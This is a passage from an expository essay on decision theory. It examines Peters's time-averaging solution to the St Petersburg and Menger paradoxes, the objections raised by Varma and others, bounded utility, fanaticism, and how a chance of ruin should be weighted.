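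g = Σ 2⁻ⁿ ln((w − c + 2ⁿ⁻¹)/w)

where Σ means that we add up the terms for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Peters would buy the ticket if g is positive, so the highest acceptable price is the one that makes g zero. The price must also be below w + 1, because a player who paid more could be left with nothing or in debt, and the logarithm would then be undefined.

This sum is finite. Once the payout exceeds the money the player has kept, final wealth is less than 2ⁿ, so its logarithm is less than 0.7n. That outcome has probability 1/2ⁿ, so the terms of the sum are eventually less than 0.7 times those of the series 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …, which adds up to 2. The hundredth toss adds 50 cents to the expected payout, as every toss does, but it adds less than 10⁻²⁸ to the growth rate of a player with $1,000.

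We can check one price by hand. Suppose a player has $2 and spends all of it on a ticket. Counting in doublings is easiest and changes only the unit of the logarithm.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Final wealth | Doublings | Probability × doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $1 | −1 | −1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $4 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $8 | 2 | 2/16 |
| 5 | 1/32 | $16 | 3 | 3/32 |
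| n | 1/2ⁿ | 2ⁿ⁻¹ dollars | n − 2 | (n − 2)/2ⁿ |

The gains are 1/8 + 2/16 + 3/32 + …, a quarter of the series above, so they sum to 1/2. They cancel the loss in the first row, so g is zero and the player breaks even at $2.

For larger fortunes, it is easier to start from the money the player keeps. If this is a dollars, the break-even condition becomes

w = (a + 1)^(1/2) × (a + 2)^(1/4) × (a + 4)^(1/8) × …

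With a = 100, the product is about 104.39, so a player with $104.39 breaks even at a price of $4.39. The same equation gives a break-even price of about $5.97 for a player with $1,000 and about $10.94 for a player with $1 million.

The price rises by about 50 cents each time wealth doubles. For the player with $1,000, the first few tosses count for almost their full 50 cents each, because their payouts are small compared with $1,000. The tenth toss counts for about 40 cents, the fifteenth for about 9 cents and the twentieth for less than a cent. Doubling the player's wealth lets roughly one more toss count in full. At this rate, a player would need about $286 billion for a $20 ticket to be worth buying.

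These prices are similar to the few dollars that people usually offer. This is only weak evidence that people think about growth over time, because Cramer's square-root utility function also gives a believable price.

The assumption about equivalent gambles is harder to defend here because the St Petersburg game pays fixed sums of money, whereas the coin always multiplies wealth by one of the same two factors. A $4.39 ticket is a different gamble for a player with $104.39 than for the same player after winning $512. Peters replies that over a long enough time, the player will face the same choice again, with the same wealth and the same ticket price. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so we can group those rounds and ask whether they make the player richer or poorer.

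But a player whose wealth keeps growing will rarely return to $104.39. The derivation is more secure if ticket prices and payouts grow in proportion to the player's wealth, as they do in the multiplicative repetition that Peters and Gell-Mann define. If the game always offered the same dollar amounts, the dynamic would be additive and no finite price would be too high.

### Bernoulli, Laplace and Kelly

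Daniel Bernoulli used the same logarithm in 1738, but he gave two different rules for the price of a ticket. In the general part of his paper, Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, compares the utility a person would gain if the ticket were free with the utility they would lose by paying for it and winning nothing. For the St Petersburg game, this makes the highest acceptable price the c for which

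Σ 2⁻ⁿ ln((w + 2ⁿ⁻¹)/w) = ln(w/(w − c))

The left side leaves out the price, even though winners also pay it. This makes little difference for a player with $1,000, for whom the rule gives a price of about $5.94 instead of $5.97. But for the player with $2, it gives $1.09 instead of $2.

Peters shows in *The trouble with Bernoulli 1738* that the rule fails even without risk. Suppose someone offers the player with $2 a guaranteed dollar. As a gift, it would multiply the player's wealth by 1.5. Under Bernoulli's rule, the player should therefore pay at most 67 cents for it, because losing that amount would divide their wealth by 1.5. But a guaranteed dollar is worth a dollar, so the rule can't be right.

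In the St Petersburg game, Bernoulli distinguished between owning a ticket and buying one. He valued a ticket already owned at exactly two ducats for someone who has nothing else, and at about three, four and six ducats for people with fortunes of 10, 100 and 1,000. For a buyer, he gave a separate equation that subtracts the price from every possible final fortune. This equation is identical to the condition that g is zero.

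Peters therefore overstated his case in 2011 when he said that Bernoulli never wrote down this condition. In his later post he acknowledges the equation, but treats it as an approximation to the faulty rule. Bernoulli's text suggests the opposite, since he presents the buyer's equation as exact and says that, for large fortunes, the value of a ticket already in hand is a good approximation to its solution.

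The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace retold Bernoulli's solution in a textbook that became a classic. Laplace, in *On Moral Expectation*, also subtracts the price from every final fortune, so his break-even condition is

Σ 2⁻ⁿ ln(w − c + 2ⁿ⁻¹) = ln w

Laplace's version of the game pays twice as much as the one here, and he calculates that someone with 107.89 francs should risk no more than 7.89 francs. If we halve the amounts to match, a player with $53.95 would pay up to $3.95.

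Peters and Gell-Mann think that Laplace corrected Bernoulli without saying so, but Laplace may have just kept the better of Bernoulli's two rules. Either way, his version became the standard one. In *Menger 1934 revisited*, Peters (2011) found only one later author, Menger, who did not make the same correction.

The logarithm came up again at Bell Labs, in a problem about noisy communication. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who receives the results of games over a private wire before the betting closes, but the results are sometimes wrong. Suppose the tips are right 60% of the time and the bets pay even money. The gambler maximises his expected wealth by betting everything each time, and it grows by 20% a bet. But he loses all his money on the first wrong tip, and the chance that he has any left after ten bets is only 0.6%.

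Kelly evaluated betting strategies by a different quantity:

G = the limit, as N grows, of (1/N) log(V_N/V₀)

Here V₀ is the gambler's starting capital and V_N is his capital after N bets. Kelly's growth rate is the same as g, except that he used logarithms to base 2. He showed that at even money, the gambler should bet a fraction of his capital equal to the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. If his tips are right 60% of the time, he should bet 20% of his capital, which then grows by about 2% a bet in the long run.

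By the same reasoning, the 1.5/0.6 coin is worth playing if the gambler can choose the stake. A gambler who stakes a quarter of their wealth in each round multiplies their total wealth by 1.125 on heads and 0.9 on tails. One heads and one tails then turn $100 into $101.25, instead of the $90 that would remain after staking everything. Bernoulli and Laplace used the average logarithm of wealth to price a fixed gamble, and Kelly used it to decide how much to stake.

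The time argument is much older than Peters's work. In *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, Thorp (1975) credits Kelly and Leo Breiman with the results that first clearly set logarithmic utility apart from other utility functions as a guide to investing. Peters and Adamou trace the technique back further, to the 1870s. Peters added the connection to ergodic theory and the argument that the technique should replace expected utility.

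### Why Peters says the logarithm is not a utility

Bernoulli and Laplace based the logarithm on what money is worth to its owner. Peters bases it on compounding, so for him g is the growth rate of the player's actual money. Kelly had already written that his gambler's reason for using the logarithm was unrelated to how the gambler valued money. Kelly added that if the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should maximise the ordinary expectation instead.

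This difference in interpretation doesn't change the price of a St Petersburg ticket. Someone who maximises expected logarithmic utility and someone who maximises long-run growth under a multiplicative dynamic accept and reject the same tickets.

It does change what we should say about people with other utility functions. One example is Cramer's square root, which Bernoulli thought was about as good as his own logarithm. A person with this utility function will accept a coin flip that raises their wealth by 55% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails, because the bet raises their expected utility by about 1%. But one heads and one tails together reduce wealth by 7%, so if the person keeps playing, their wealth and its square root will almost certainly shrink towards zero. Expected utility theory counts this person as rational, with an unusual taste for risk. Peters and Adamou think the person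 is making a mistake even by their own standards, since the utility they actually experience goes down over time.

Peters also treats personal circumstances as secondary, and says it is very difficult to think of a case where taking more risk than the log criterion allows would be beneficial. Bernoulli's paper contains a plausible case, that of a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs another 2,000 to buy his freedom. Suppose we offer him a 60% chance of doubling his money and a 40% chance of being left with 500 ducats. The time-average growth rate is about −0.14, so the log criterion rejects the bet, but he might take it because winning would buy his freedom. Unlike a growth rate of money, a utility function can represent how much he wants to be free.

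The two interpretations also make different assumptions about the future. A person who values money logarithmically can use the formula even if they will buy only one ticket. Peters's interpretation requires a sequence of equivalent gambles, and he accepts that time averages are meaningless without one.

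## Does time averaging also answer Menger's faster-growing game?

Time averaging does limit what a player should pay for Menger's game. The limit is the price at which the player could go bankrupt. Under the log criterion, the player should accept any lower price, even one that leaves them with a single cent half the time. Peters takes this limit as proof that Menger was wrong to rule out unbounded utility functions. The finance professor Jayanth Varma correctly replies that Menger's argument works without any ticket price.

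### What Menger left out

Menger tied the prizes to the player's wealth, W. If the first heads comes on toss n, the game pays

W exp(2ⁿ) − W

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. A player with a free ticket therefore ends up with exactly W exp(2ⁿ), and the natural logarithm of their wealth rises by 2ⁿ. For a player who starts with $10,000, the first few rows are as follows:

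| First heads on toss | Probability | Payout | Rise in log wealth | Probability × rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $63,890.56 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $535,981.50 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $29.8 million | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $88.9 billion | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | $790 quadrillion | 32 | 1 |

Every row adds 1, so the expected logarithm is infinite. Leading economists accepted for decades that this rules out unbounded utility. Paul Samuelson called Menger's paper "a modern classic that stands above all criticism". Peters wrote in *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) that he knew of nobody who had explicitly disagreed.

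Peters first objects that Menger's calculation leaves out the ticket price. Menger worked out the expected gain from a free ticket, found it infinite, and seems to have assumed that it must outweigh the loss from paying any finite price. Peters points out that if only gains counted, every ordinary lottery ticket would be worth buying at any price, since any ticket that might win something has a positive expected payout.

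The smallest payout in Menger's game is about 6.4 times the player's wealth. Someone who pays their entire $10,000 gets at least $63,890.56 back, so they would have to borrow a great deal before they could lose anything. Yet Menger also thought it obvious that no normal person would risk a fortune, or even a large part of one, on this game. Peters suspects that Menger didn't notice how different paying is from risking here. In the original St Petersburg game the two are nearly the same, because the smallest prize is $1 and a player who pays $100 risks $99. Peters offers a repaired version of Menger's game that pays exp(2ⁿ) dollars whatever the player's wealth, which makes the first three prizes $7.39, $54.60 and $2,980.96 and keeps the expected logarithm infinite.

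The more serious objection is that the logarithm of wealth falls towards minus infinity as wealth falls towards zero, so buying a ticket can bring an unlimited loss as well as an unlimited gain. Under Bernoulli's two-step rule, the loss from paying a price P is ln(W/(W − P)), which grows without limit as P approaches W. Peters compares this loss with the gain from versions of the game that allow at most N tosses. Each toss adds 1 to the gain, and his formula for the highest acceptable price is W(1 − exp(−N)). For the player with $10,000, this price is $6,321 for one toss, $9,933 for five and $9,999.55 for ten, and it stays below $10,000 however many tosses the game allows.

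Peters notes that Bernoulli's rule, which undervalues even a guaranteed dollar, is too cautious here. It rejects a $20,000 ticket that guarantees the buyer a profit of at least $43,890.56.

### A finite price that says little about the prizes

The log criterion subtracts the price from each final fortune, so in Menger's game the growth rate is

g = Σ 2⁻ⁿ ln(exp(2ⁿ) − P/W)

If P is below W exp(2), every term is finite and the later ones are very close to 1, so the sum is infinite. If P equals W exp(2), which is $73,890.56 for a player with $10,000, a first toss of heads leaves the player with nothing and the first term is minus infinity. Peters concludes that the log criterion advises against the game at that price or above, and that Menger's paradox therefore has a mathematical solution.

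Peters and Gell-Mann add that at this price the sum becomes "−∞ + ∞", which has no definite value. They conclude that the player should refuse. The infinite loss occurs at a price someone could name, and it represents a bankruptcy from which the player can't recover under a multiplicative dynamic. The infinite gain requires an unlimited number of tosses.

The refusal price is easier to understand once we subtract the certain part of the payout. Suppose the player pays $73,890.55, which requires borrowing $63,890.55. Even the smallest payout repays the loan and leaves them one cent, so they are in effect staking $9,999.99 on the first toss. Half the time it lands heads, and they are left with that cent. If it lands tails, they finish with at least $472,090.95.

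W exp(2) is the price at which the player would be staking everything they own. Under the log criterion, the player won't do that for any prize, so the refusal price doesn't depend on the second prize or any later one. In the repaired version, the same player will pay any price below $10,007.39. At the highest such price in whole cents, they again end up with about a cent half the time. A gambler who cared only about expected dollars, but refused to risk bankruptcy, would stop at the same prices.

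In the ordinary St Petersburg game, by contrast, the log criterion limits a player with $1,000 to a price of $5.97, far below the ruin price of $1,001, because above that limit the cost outweighs the prizes. In Menger's game, the criterion rejects a price only if it could ruin the player. Menger's remark that no normal person would risk a fortune on the game now looks reasonable, if "risk" refers to the money the player could actually lose.

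The criterion also doesn't distinguish good deals from bad ones below the refusal price. The growth rate is infinite at a price of $1 and at $73,890.55, so a player who looked only at growth rates would have no reason to prefer the lower price. They also couldn't rank Menger's game against a version that pays the square of each final fortune, or against one that pays out only if a separate coin lands heads, because all three games have an infinite growth rate.

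### Eight tosses are enough

It would be natural to blame the infinite number of prizes, but the log criterion gives the same advice in a game with at most eight tosses. Peters uses shortened games that refund the ticket if heads never comes, and the refund is essential here, because a player who had borrowed $63,890.55 and got nothing back would be bankrupt. At a price of $73,890.55, the calculation is as follows:

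| First heads on toss | Probability | Wealth multiplied by | Contribution to g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.0000011 | −6.86 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 47 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 2,974 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 8.9 million | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 7.9 × 10¹³ | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 6.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.00 |
| 7 | 1/128 | 3.9 × 10⁵⁵ | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1/256 | 1.5 × 10¹¹¹ | 1.00 |
| No heads | 1/256 | 1 | 0 |

The total is about 0.10, so the player should buy. With a limit of seven tosses, it would be about −0.90 and the player should refuse. The decision therefore depends on a 1-in-256 chance of multiplying $10,000 by about 10¹¹¹.

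Peters and Gell-Mann respond to prizes like that by saying that amounts of money, and of anything money could represent, are always finite, so it is more natural to limit wealth than utility. This does remove the infinities. But suppose that no prize can take the player's wealth above $1 quadrillion, with no limit on the number of tosses. The log criterion then gives a normal break-even price of about $73,889.44, and the cap has lowered the acceptable price by little more than a dollar. A player who pays the break-even price has $1.12 left half the time.

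### Would repeating the game help?

In his earlier paper on the St Petersburg game, Peters defends the advice to go so close to ruin by arguing that a player who can play equivalent games as often as they like will eventually recover their losses, however near to bankruptcy they come. This defence fits Menger's game better than the ordinary game in one respect, because the prizes scale with the player's wealth, so someone with one cent left can buy a ticket for about seven cents and try again.

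In the eight-toss game, though, recovery can take a very long time. A growth rate of 0.10 is a gain of about 11% a round, but the logarithm of wealth typically moves by about 25 in a single round, some 240 times its average gain. The player needs about 57,000 rounds, or 156 years at one round a day, to have roughly an 84% chance of being ahead. Two bad rounds in a row also create a practical problem, because they leave the player with about a millionth of a cent.

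Peters asks whether it is advisable to pay a price just below W exp(2), and concedes that real people would be "ill-advised to take this criterion literally" in Menger's game or the repaired version. He says such games are so unusual that an offer to play one would be a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity, and that mathematics can't help much with a single event. He still thinks the mathematics is correct for someone who could play as often as they liked.

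Peters said that his answer to the ordinary St Petersburg game gave a finite price, and that this price was close to what people actually offer. In Menger's game he can claim only that the price is finite. This is a bigger concession than it may seem, because the original complaint against expected value was that it gave prices no sensible person would pay, and the log criterion now does the same.

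The full game causes a further difficulty, even for a player who never dies. With free tickets, the logarithm of wealth rises by 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Apart from a factor of two, these are the payouts of the St Petersburg game. The average rise per round therefore doesn't converge to a finite value. It is typically around 10 after a thousand rounds and around 20 after a million.

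The change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic for the coin that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, but not for the full Menger game. The usual reason for trusting the logarithm therefore doesn't apply to the Menger game.

### Playing without a coin

One objection to Peters is that the St Petersburg game doesn't have to be played over time. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, replaces the series of tosses with one random number between 0 and 1. If we write the number in binary, the first 1 after the point is in the first place with probability 1/2, in the second with probability 1/4, and so on. The player's payoff depends on that place. The number could come from the moment at which an unstable atomic nucleus decays, which is a single event. Varma argues that this leaves nothing to average over time.

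He also describes a game scored backwards from the last toss. The organiser tosses a coin until heads outnumber tails, which takes N tosses, and then tosses a second coin N times. The game pays $1 if the second coin's last heads came on the final toss, $2 if it came one toss earlier, and so on. The average value of N is infinite, and so is the expected payout.

A player can't watch their prize grow during this game, because even after a long run of tails near the end, heads on the final toss reduces the payout to $1. Varma says the prize oscillates wildly rather than growing over time. He adds that a simpler version, with N fixed at a million, has an expected payout of half a million dollars, although most people would offer less than $10 for it.

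Both games fail as objections to Peters because he never averages over tosses. In the paper that Varma criticises, Peters assumes that each lottery is instantaneous and explains in a footnote that a round means one complete sequence of tosses. Peters and Gell-Mann likewise treat the length of a round as independent of the number of tosses. They measure the growth of the player's wealth from one lottery to the next.

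If we draw a random number in each round instead of tossing a coin, the probabilities and payouts stay the same, and a player with $1,000 still breaks even at a price of $5.97. The backwards game changes the odds a little, since it pays nothing if the second coin never lands heads. But no prize becomes more likely, so the log criterion still gives a finite price. Varma's random number would be a problem for Peters only if the player could draw it just once, and Peters already says his method doesn't cover that case.

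### What would you give up for a free ticket?

Varma's other objection, which first appeared in a blog post soon after Peters's paper on Menger, is much better. In *St. Petersburg, Menger and slippery infinities*, Varma agrees that a person with logarithmic utility won't pay a trillion dollars to play Menger's game, but says that the same person would rather play the game for free than receive a trillion dollars for certain. Playing for free can't bankrupt anyone, so the infinite loss that Peters relies on doesn't arise.

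In his later paper, Varma takes the exact distinction from Samuelson. Let Xₙ be the payout if the first heads comes on toss n. The highest price a person would pay is the f for which

U(W) = Σ 2⁻ⁿ U(W − f + Xₙ)

and the sure sum that they would value exactly as much as a free ticket is the f* for which

U(W + f*) = Σ 2⁻ⁿ U(W + Xₙ)

In the ordinary St Petersburg game, f and f* are almost the same. For a player with $100 and logarithmic utility, f is about $4.36 and f* is about $4.39. In Menger's game, f can't exceed the ruin price, while f* is infinite.

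This distinction also explains the missing ticket price. Samuelson says that Bernoulli and Menger mostly asked how much money you would have to give someone to make them as well off as the game's winnings would, which doesn't involve a ticket price. Varma therefore denies that Menger made a mathematical mistake, and says that Menger never claimed anyone would pay an infinite price. But Menger contributed to the confusion, because his remark about a normal person risking a fortune is about buying a ticket. Peters is right that Kenneth Arrow's later summary, in which the player would pay any finite amount, is wrong for logarithmic utility.

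It is closer to the truth for some other functions. Cramer's square root is zero at zero wealth, so ruin is only a finite loss. A player with $10,000 and this utility function will pay as much as $10,004 for a ticket to a game that pays $4, $16, $64 and so on, accepting an even chance of having nothing left. Menger's conclusion was about every unbounded utility function, and the infinite loss at ruin protects only players whose utility, like the logarithm, falls without limit as wealth approaches zero.

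Varma's comparison works just as well for growth rates, so it still applies if Peters replies that he doesn't use utility. Suppose that in each round a player can multiply their wealth by 100 million, which turns $10,000 into a trillion dollars, or take a free ticket for Menger's game. The sure option has a growth rate of about 18.4. The ticket's growth rate is infinite, and even a version limited to 19 tosses, with no prize after 19 tails, has a rate of 19. The log criterion therefore favours the ticket, although in 15 rounds out of 16 the ticket would turn $10,000 into less than $90 billion. A player who always took the ticket would typically need a few hundred thousand rounds to overtake one who always took the sure option.

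This is the infinite-expectation problem again, with growth rates in place of utilities. As before, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a ticket would beat the sure option.

### How much of Menger's conclusion remains?

In *Ergodicity in Economics*, the economist Luciano Andreozzi (2021) defends bounded utility against a different example, a lottery made up of several gambles, which Peters published in 2019. He argues that the example looks paradoxical only because Peters assumes, without saying so, an unbounded utility function for money. Decision theorists already knew that unbounded functions lead to results like this, so Andreozzi doesn't think Peters has found a weakness in the standard theory. He also finds Peters's case against requiring a bound "unconvincing".

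Andreozzi relies on a variant of a theorem by Matthew Rabin, who showed in 2000 that people's choices about small bets have surprising implications for large ones. For example, suppose someone values an extra dollar less the richer they are, and would refuse an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 however rich they became. The value they place on an extra dollar must then fall by at least one eleventh each time their wealth rises by $210. Gains that shrink this quickly add up to a finite total, so the person's utility function has an upper bound. Someone with logarithmic utility, by contrast, would accept the bet once they had more than $1,100.

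A bounded utility function can therefore come from fairly ordinary preferences, without any game that has infinitely many prizes. But this doesn't show that everyone ought to have one. A person who becomes willing to take the $110 bet when they are rich isn't obviously irrational. Andreozzi's argument answers Peters's example for people who accept a bound, but it gives others little reason to accept one.

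Ford and Kay (2023) criticize Peters's approach more broadly in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, contending that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen, Connaughton and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Peters, replied that Ford and Kay misunderstand their theory. Ford and Kay have a point about Menger's game, at least. Peters himself says that a once-in-a-lifetime offer leaves the player with a moral decision that mathematics can't make, so that decision must depend on something about the player.

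Menger's argument shows that for every unbounded utility function, some possible game ranks above every certain, finite prize. The same is true of the log criterion. Only a bounded function avoids this for all possible games. But a person with an unbounded function would not necessarily pay any price for a ticket, and Peters was right to correct economists who said they would.

To get from there to Menger's claim that utility must be bounded, we also have to assume that a good theory should handle games whose prizes grow without limit. Peters and Gell-Mann reject this assumption when they say that wealth is always finite. But a limit on wealth also limits its logarithm, so they have in a sense accepted a ceiling on utility by putting one on money. Seidl (2012) makes a similar complaint in *The Petersburg Paradox*, where he regards the proposed solutions in general as disguised attempts to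 justify bounded utility. A ceiling on dollars is easy to believe in because somebody has to pay them out. It is harder to say what the ceiling would be for days of life, or for the number of people who will ever live.

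## Does time averaging stop tiny probabilities from dominating when payoffs are finite?

Time averaging does not stop tiny probabilities from dominating. Under the log criterion, a long shot needs a far bigger prize than it would under an ordinary expectation, but some finite prize is always big enough, so the criterion is fanatical. It also gives infinite weight to any chance of ruin. An upper limit on wealth reduces the first problem and a wealth floor above zero reduces the second, but neither bound follows from time averaging.

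### A long shot against a sure doubling

Suppose you can either double your wealth for certain or take a probability p of multiplying it by M, with no loss if you fail. The sure option has a growth rate of ln 2 and the long shot has a growth rate of p ln M. Under the log criterion, the long shot is therefore better whenever

M > 2^(1/p)

For a 10% chance, the prize has to multiply your wealth by more than 1,024. For a 1% chance the figure is about 10³⁰, and for a one-in-a-million chance it is about 10^301,030. Someone who maximised expected dollars would take the one-in-a-million chance if the prize multiplied their wealth by just over a million.

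If the safe option multiplies your wealth by k instead of 2, the long shot needs a multiplier above k^(1/p), which is still finite. Taking the logarithm twice wouldn't remove the fanaticism, because log log x also grows without limit, as a reader of Kosonen's *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* points out.

The criterion gives the correct choice over a long enough time. A player who took the one-in-a-million chance every day would win about once in 2,700 years, and each win would more than make up for the million doublings missed. The choice seems absurd because nobody has that much time and no prize could be that large.

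### What a limit on wealth changes

Peters and Gell-Mann would rule out such prizes by putting a bound on wealth instead of utility.

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, estimate how high such a bound might be. In one calculation, they assume that the entire mass of the Milky Way is turned into about 4 × 10⁴⁰ people, who each produce a million dollars of goods a year. Annual output would then be about 4 × 10³² times the world's 2020 level.

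Suppose, more generously, that wealth can grow by a factor of up to 10⁵⁰, or about 166 doublings. Under the logarithm, a prize that delivers all of them at once is worth 166 sure doublings, so it needs a chance of about one in 166, or 0.6%, to beat one sure doubling. Under a linear function, a chance of about 10⁻⁵⁰ is enough. The table gives the lowest probability at which the best possible long shot beats a sure doubling. Its last column uses a bounded function, 1 − 1/x, where x is the multiple of present wealth.

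| Largest possible multiplier | Straight line | Logarithm | 1 − 1/x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 50% |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 3% | 50% |
| 10⁵⁰ | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0.6% | 50% |
| 10¹·⁰⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹·⁰⁰⁰ | 0.03% | 50% |

Any of these caps removes infinite expectations for all three functions, which resolves Menger's game. But a person with the linear function and a cap of 10⁵⁰ would still give up a sure doubling for one chance in 10⁴⁹ of reaching the cap. Whether tiny probabilities stop dominating depends on the shape of the function.

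A cap on wealth also bounds its logarithm and every other increasing function with finite values, so even a straight line would meet Menger's requirement that utility be bounded. Once everyone accepts a cap, the share of a curve's total rise that comes from the first doubling of wealth is what matters in practice. That share is half for 1 − 1/x, one part in 166 for the logarithm, and about one part in 10⁵⁰ for the straight line.

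The source of the ceiling is still disputed. A ceiling on utility comes from a person's preferences and holds whatever the world is like, whereas the claim that wealth has a ceiling is factual and could be wrong, or the ceiling could be much less restrictive than it looks.

Such ceilings can vary enormously. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the part of the galaxy reachable in the next 100,000 years could store at most 10¹³⁴ bits, so the largest number it could hold is 2 raised to the power 10¹³⁴. They doubt that anyone's values consist of storing large numbers. But if value could be that large, the lowest acceptable probability under the logarithm would fall from 0.6% to 10⁻¹³⁴.

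They also can't rule out physical laws that allow infinite value, although they point out that discoveries in physics have tended to tighten limits. One commenter on *The Upper Limit of Value*, a forum post about the paper, puts the chance that we are wrong about physics being finite above 0.1%. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, describe improbable but possible physical scenarios in which our actions have infinite predictable effects.

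Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that no cap exists, and a project would multiply your wealth by 10³⁰² in that case but do nothing otherwise. The project gives a higher expected logarithm of wealth than a sure doubling, so a cap fully protects only someone who is certain it exists.

Peters could reply that this isn't a repeated gamble, since the laws of physics don't change from round to round. A player who bets on a loophole a thousand times either wins every time or loses every time, so no player's growth rate is p ln M. Sandberg and Manheim similarly say that repeated chances can't justify risk neutrality about a single yes-or-no question in physics. But if the reply is right, time averaging gives the player no guidance on this bet, so it can't justify refusing it.

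Sandberg and Manheim also want a lower limit on the probabilities that we take into account. They imagine Robert, who gives up a sure dollar for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of $100 billion. Suppose he won, and his bank balance, the newspapers and everyone he knew together provided evidence of this at odds of 10⁵⁰ to 1. He should still be almost certain that he hadn't won. They find it absurd to choose a bet for an outcome you could never believe had happened. But they set the limit on possible evidence at odds of about e^(10¹²³) to 1, which would rule out hardly any of the long shots philosophers discuss and would allow Robert's own bet.

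A cap on wealth also causes a problem for the time average itself. If the cap is 10⁵⁰ times present wealth, growth of 2% a year would reach it in about 5,800 years. Over unlimited time, every strategy that avoids ruin and doesn't shrink wealth towards zero would therefore have an average growth rate of zero. The log criterion can only compare growth over periods that end well before anyone reaches the cap. Sandberg and Manheim expect exponential growth to fail even without a fixed cap, because nothing travels faster than light and the space we can reach grows only as the cube of time. At 2% a year, world output would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times its present level after 100,000 years, which they think is physically impossible.

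### A chance of losing everything

The long shots so far leave you no worse off when they fail. Kosonen describes a magic potion that will almost certainly kill you, but has a tiny chance of giving you, your family and your friends an extremely long and happy life. If we count death as zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, so under the log criterion you should refuse the potion however good the possible reward is.

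That looks like the right answer, but you would also have to refuse a much better potion, one that has a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing you and otherwise gives you the same long life. Peters accepts the equivalent for money, as his refusal price for Menger's game showed. Under that rule, losing 99.99% of your wealth for certain is better than a one-in-a-trillion risk of losing all of it. A tiny probability then outweighs every finite good, which is the kind of verdict that critics of fanaticism wanted to avoid.

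If every option carries some chance of ruin, the criterion can't rank them. For example, a patient might have a 1% chance of dying with an operation and a 20% chance without it. Both options have an expected logarithm of minus infinity, so the criterion doesn't favor the operation.

Following a single path through time doesn't stop tiny probabilities from dominating. If a civilisation faces a constant probability r of extinction each year, its chance of surviving T years is (1 − r)^T, which tends to zero for any r above zero. With an annual risk of one in 10,000, the chance of survival falls to half after about 6,900 years. With a risk of one in a million, that takes about 690,000 years. Almost anyone would prefer the second civilisation's prospects, but in the limit both are extinct and have a growth rate of minus infinity.

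The result is different if the risk falls quickly enough. For example, if it is 1% in the first century and halves every century after that, the chance of surviving for ever is about 98%. So the long-run average differs between a civilisation that might last for ever and one that can't, but it is the same whether a civilisation will probably last a century or a million years.

### Putting a floor above zero

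One way to restore the comparisons is to count ruin as a very small positive amount instead of zero. If that floor is 10⁻¹⁰ of present wealth, ruin counts as about 33 halvings, so a sure halving is as bad as about a 3% chance of ruin. If the floor is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, ruin counts as about 332 halvings, and a sure halving is as bad as about a 0.3% chance of ruin. The patient can now choose the operation, because a 1% chance of a large finite loss is better than a 20% chance of the same loss.

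The difficulty is choosing the floor. With money, someone might pick one cent. If the state variable is a population of eight billion, the natural floor is one person, or about 10⁻¹⁰ of the total. Under the log criterion, the certain death of four billion people would then be about as bad as a 3% chance that everyone dies. Someone who cares mostly about future generations may think this gives extinction far too little weight. A floor of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would give extinction ten times as much weight, but that floor doesn't correspond to any number of people.

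The multiplicative dynamic implies only that wealth which reaches zero stays there. It doesn't determine how bad that is compared with losing half one's wealth, which is a value judgement of the sort Peters hoped to avoid when he got rid of utility functions.

A floor also makes the potion attractive again. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁰ and a cap of 10⁵⁰, the largest prize moves a player five times as far up the logarithmic scale as ruin moves them down. The player should therefore accept any chance of ruin below five in six if the prize is big enough. Without a cap, a big enough prize would justify any chance of ruin short of certainty.

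In one case from the economics of AI, the answer depends on giving ruin a finite value. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) asks when faster growth from AI would be worth a risk of human extinction. According to a LessWrong discussion, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth*, Jones represents extinction as everyone's utility going to zero, which is a finite loss. With logarithmic utility, he finds that large gains in consumption can be worth a one-in-three chance of extinction. *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), describes the gain as a 50-fold rise in consumption and the risk as 1% a year. Over 40 years, that risk comes to about a third.

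If we treat this as a single gamble at its break-even point, a two-in-three chance of gaining ln 50 balances a one-in-three chance of losing 2 ln 50, so extinction counts as a fall to 1/2,500 of present consumption. Peters's criterion uses the same logarithm and differs only in treating extinction as a fall to zero, so it would reject even a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction.

Jones also tries utility functions that flatten faster, including ones on which an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much when consumption doubles. These functions are bounded above, which limits how much any amount of growth can add and therefore how much risk it can justify. They make him much more cautious about extinction. The LessWrong discussion gives about 2% as the smallest acceptable risk in his results, for a case in which AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year and doesn't help people live longer. Jones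 adds that the findings extend even to a singularity, in which growth becomes explosive.

### Should any chance of ruin decide the matter?

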